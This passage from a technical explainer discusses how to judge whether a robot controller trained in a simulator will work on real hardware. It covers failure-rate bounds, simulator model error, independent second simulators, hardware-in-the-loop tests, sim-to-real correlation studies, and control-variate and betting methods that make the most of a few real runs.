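| Learned correction | Structural errors in recorded conditions | Errors in conditions the data do not include | From under 10 minutes to about half an hour in the examples, again after each large change of controller | None directly, but early rounds may run poor controllers on the machine |
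| Limits on the search | Errors that only extreme or abrupt behaviour reaches | Errors in ordinary operation | Trials to choose the limits | Agility or foresight; a fixed cut-off gave six times the penalty's error in fast flight |

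## What passing tests in the training simulator shows

After applying such remedies, an engineer still has to decide whether the finished controller is ready for the machine. Suppose it has just completed 10,000 runs without a failure in the simulator that trained it. The argument that it will also work on the machine goes like this:

1. The controller never failed in 10,000 simulated runs, so it rarely fails in the simulator.
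2. The simulated runs cover the same mix of starting positions, loads and weather that the machine will meet.
3. The simulator correctly predicts what the machine does in the states that this controller reaches.
4. Therefore the controller will rarely fail on the machine.

Optimization undermines the claim that the simulator is right in the states this controller reaches, though it does not affect the statistics of the 10,000 runs or the choice of test conditions. With a controller from elsewhere, the simulator's errors might be as likely to show false failures as to hide real ones. But training kept this controller because it scored well in this simulator, and errors that hide failures raise the score, so training favours controllers whose failures do not show up in the simulator.

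### Ten thousand runs without a failure

If a controller fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, we rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand simulated runs without a failure therefore bound the simulated failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, and a million runs bound it at 3 in a million.

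More runs, or runs with new random seeds (the numbers that determine the simulator's chance events), reduce only the sampling error. In the invented example of the machine whose simulator leaves out breakdowns, the full-speed controller would pass a million simulated runs of 100 steps as easily as 10,000. On the real machine, which has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step, 63 per cent of such runs would end in a breakdown.

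A bound on the real failure rate needs an allowance for model error. Suppose that, averaged over the steps this controller takes, the simulator puts a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states. By the same reasoning as in the simulation lemma, a run of T steps then has

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + Tε

With T = 100 and ε at 1 in 10,000, model error can add a percentage point, more than 30 times the bound from sampling. Reducing this contribution to 3 in 10,000 would require an ε of 3 in a million. To establish that by observation alone, an engineer would need about a million steps on the machine without seeing it depart from the model. Those steps would take 10,000 real runs, which would themselves test the controller directly. Knowledge of the physics can replace some of this observation by ruling out whole kinds of error, but extra simulated runs cannot.

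### Accuracy measured on other behaviour

Engineers usually check a simulator against recordings of an earlier controller. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how misleading such a check can be. They used 192 recorded steps of a physical robot arm to calculate error margins for a published world model that predicts features of camera images. The margins were meant to contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time, and they did when the test steps came from the same mix of movements as the calibration steps. When the calibration mix favoured small movements and the test mix favoured large ones, the margins contained the true outcome only 55 per cent of the time, although the world model had not changed.

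Reweighting the calibration steps to match the test mix brought the figure back to 91 per cent. But the 500 calibration samples then carried only as much information as 73 ordinary ones, and reweighting cannot help with movements that are missing from the recordings. Mittal and Gupta changed the mix artificially instead of running a new controller, so the drop to 55 per cent illustrates the problem but is not typical.

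### A second simulator

One easy check is to run the finished controller in another simulator, built independently from different equations or data. A controller that relied on an error in the first simulator will probably lose its advantage in the second, unless both have the same error. Two simulators can share an error if they use the same physics engine, as Habitat and iGibson do, or the same input data. For example, He and colleagues tested their virtual-power-plant controllers in OpenDSS on 300 scenarios, which drew on the same kinds of weather, building and car-charging records as the training runs. If those records had cars leaving later than they would in practice, tests in either simulator would miss the error.

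The second simulator is an independent check only as long as nobody uses it to choose controllers. Suppose training produces 20 finalists with equal scores in the first simulator. Their returns on the real machine still vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the second simulator adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. If the engineer tests only one finalist, its score in the second simulator is right on average. If the engineer tests all 20 and keeps the one with the highest score, that controller's real return is on average nearly 4 points better than a typical finalist's, but its score in the second simulator is nearly 8 points too high. Choosing this way is sensible, but it makes the winning score subject to the optimizer's curse, as the first simulator's score already was.

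Retuning a controller until it passes the second simulator also makes that simulator a weaker test. If an unsafe controller has a 5 per cent chance of passing because of an error in the second simulator, 20 independent attempts give a 64 per cent chance that at least one unsafe controller passes. An automatic search can make thousands of attempts and use the second simulator's scores to guide them. The second simulator has then become a training simulator, and the controller needs a different independent test.

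*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, proposes measuring the damage by dividing a controller's improvement on a score that training never used by its improvement on the training score. A ratio of 1 means the controller improved equally on both scores, and a negative ratio means it got worse on the independent one. The TCV team's stricter reward has a ratio of −1, because it reduced the boundary error in simulation but increased it by the same amount on the tokamak.

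### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real components, such as the control computer, a motor or a power supply, to a simulation of the rest of the machine. The real components have their own delays, rounding and faults, so engineers don't have to model those. Such a test could have revealed that one of TCV's power supplies gets stuck, if that power supply had been connected, and could have caught the corrupted settings file on the dancing humanoid's control computer.

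The controller can still exploit errors in whatever remains simulated. If engineers connected the village hall's real thermostat and heater controls to the simulator that leaves out the walls, the late start would still pass the test.

### How well simulated tests predict real ones

Engineers can also test the simulator itself by running several controllers both in it and on the robot and comparing the results, as in the LoCoBot study that introduced the SRCC. Many robotics teams have done this since 2025. *ProWorld* (2026) and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) use video networks as simulators. *WorldComposer* (2026) builds simulated scenes that resemble the real ones, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators.

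| Study | What it compared | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| *ProWorld* | 3 controllers on 4 tasks | 0.95 |
| *WorldComposer* | 4 controllers on 3 tasks | 0.91 |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 1 controller under different changes to the scene | 0.86 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 controllers on up to 9 tasks, in each of 3 simulators | 0.79 (REALM), 0.73 (VLA-Arena), 0.40 (SIMPLER) |

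The correlations for the three simulators in the last row differ widely even though the controllers and the real robot were the same, so a high correlation in one simulator does not justify trusting another. The correlations are also imprecise. REALM's highest, 0.88 for tasks with unfamiliar objects, is based on five controllers, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around it runs from about 0 to 0.99.

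Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in almost every case, but the controllers ranked in the same order. The Veo simulator also underestimated success. Overestimates are more dangerous. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a world model that showed a robot lifting a milk carton when the recorded attempt had failed.

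Some studies therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, which measures the size of the ranking mistakes in terms of real performance. A controller's violation is the largest real performance difference between it and any controller that the simulator misranks against it, or zero if there is none. The metric is the average of these violations over all controllers. If three controllers really succeed 80, 70 and 40 per cent of the time and the simulator swaps the best two, the violations are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, or 6.7 on average.

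What a simulated test shows also depends on how the study runs it. The high correlation in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* came from 90 matched sessions for each controller. The world model received each session's first image and the controller's sequence of actions, then predicted the remaining images. The controller did not react to the predicted images, so the test could not show whether an early error in the video would have changed its later actions.

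Realistic images are not a good sign of accuracy either. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models with real robot runs. The best models for testing controllers were those that followed the robot's commands correctly over long runs, not necessarily those with the most realistic frames.

Training controllers in the simulator used for testing can make its results better at predicting real performance, up to a point. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that results in simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones did not reliably predict real performance until the controllers had also trained on some simulated data, which made them less sensitive to small visual differences. In *A Practical Recipe*, a little training on demonstrations in REALM raised the average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was worse than with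 no such training at showing which changes to a task hurt the controllers most. The paper attributes this to the controllers overfitting to the simulator. These controllers were imitating demonstrations, and training that searches for high scores might do more damage.

Wan and colleagues report that every agreement rate in their survey came from behaviour that nobody had optimized against the scoring method. They argue that good average accuracy is enough to rank such behaviour, but that a score used in training must have no exploitable region. The correlations above therefore don't show that a simulator can judge a controller trained in it by reward search.

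### Adding a few real runs

Real trials need no assumption about the simulator, but few teams can run many of them. By the formula used for simulated runs, 30 real runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the failure rate, and it takes 300 to lower that bound to 1 per cent.

Control variates get more information out of each real run. A control variate is a quantity that varies along with the one being measured and has a known average. Here it is the simulated result, whose average the engineer can find by running the simulator many times. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use the idea to improve training, but the same formula works for testing:

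estimate = real average − λ · (simulated average for the same runs − simulated average for all runs)

Suppose a controller succeeds in 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. The engineer picks 20 of the starting conditions at random and repeats them on the robot, where the controller succeeds 14 times, or 70 per cent. In simulation it succeeded in 17 of the same 20, or 85 per cent. These 20 were therefore slightly harder than average, so with λ = 1 the estimate becomes 70 − (85 − 90) = 75 per cent.

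The simulator was 15 points too optimistic in those 20 runs, but this does not bias the estimate. If the engineer picks the starting conditions at random, the two simulated averages are equal in expectation, so the correction averages zero however wrong the simulator is. This holds for any λ fixed in advance. (Choosing λ from the same 20 runs can introduce a small bias.)

Using the simulator makes the estimate more precise. If the simulated and real results differed in only three of the 20 runs, the standard error falls from 10 to 8 percentage points, which would take about 33 real runs without the simulator. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the run-by-run correlation between simulated and real results.

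Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects, with 60 paired trials at a time. The method saved over 25 per cent of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72, over 20 per cent when it was 0.59, and none when it was −0.05. The formula suggests a saving of about half at 0.72, but they used λ = 1 and required confidence intervals guaranteed to hold for small samples. Beyond a few thousand simulated runs, adding more hardly narrowed the intervals, because the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of real trials.

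*Sim2Val* (2025) reported a much larger reduction in the number of real drives needed to test self-driving cars, using a detailed simulator to replay recorded drives. For one measure of how close the car came to other objects at intersections, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 paired drives gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone.

If engineers cannot reproduce each real run in simulation, they can train a network to predict the real results from other data, such as tests of earlier controllers. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4 per cent this way. The estimate remains unbiased only if the network was not trained on the real runs used for the correction.

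Control variates add no information when a controller succeeds in every run in its training simulator. The simulated average is then 100 per cent both for the paired runs and overall, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the real average, no better or worse than it would be without the simulator. The method also helps little with rare failures. If 20 paired runs contain no failures in simulation or on the robot, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the real runs alone are still consistent with a rate of up to 14 per cent. Each newly trained controller also needs new paired runs because, as Wan and colleagues point out, a correction measured for one controller may not hold for the next.

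*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a set of simulators to bet on real results. To test whether the true success rate could be 50 per cent, the program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each real run before it happens. If the rate is 50 per cent, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. Suppose the simulators predict success and the program bets so that each success multiplies its money by 1.8 and each failure by 0.2. Six successes in a row bring it to 34 units, which rules out a rate of 50 per cent.

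Repeating this for every possible rate gives a confidence interval. Inaccurate simulators lead to losing bets, which widen the interval but don't invalidate it. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those from other methods. With 30 or fewer real results, they were about a third narrower.

### Where simulated tests are useful

Rejecting bad controllers in simulation takes less human work than testing them on a robot. Ma and colleagues cite one robot evaluation in which 2,500 real runs took 100 hours of human work. A controller that fails even in the simulator that trained it, where the errors have probably worked in its favour, is probably not worth running on the robot. Rejection can go wrong too, because some simulators are harder than reality. A strict pass mark would have ruled out the Spot controllers trained in iGibson, which did far better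 on the robot than in simulation.

A simulator can also rank candidate controllers if its rankings of similar controllers have matched their rankings in the real world. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared simulated and real success at several points during training. For one controller that packed toys, both success rates peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen considerably by 7,000. A simulator not used in training can therefore help an engineer decide when to stop training.

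Some tests are too dangerous to run on a real robot. The Veo team generated scenes with hazards such as sharp objects or a person within reach, gave the robot ambiguous instructions, and watched the predicted videos for unsafe behaviour. They then reproduced some of it on the real robot. Even if a video is wrong in its details, engineers can use the failure it shows to decide what to investigate under controlled conditions. If the simulator shows no failure and the test is too dangerous to repeat on the machine, engineers have no real result with which to correct the simulated one. They then need a safeguard that does not depend on the simulator, such as the automatic shutdown system that the TCV team recommends.
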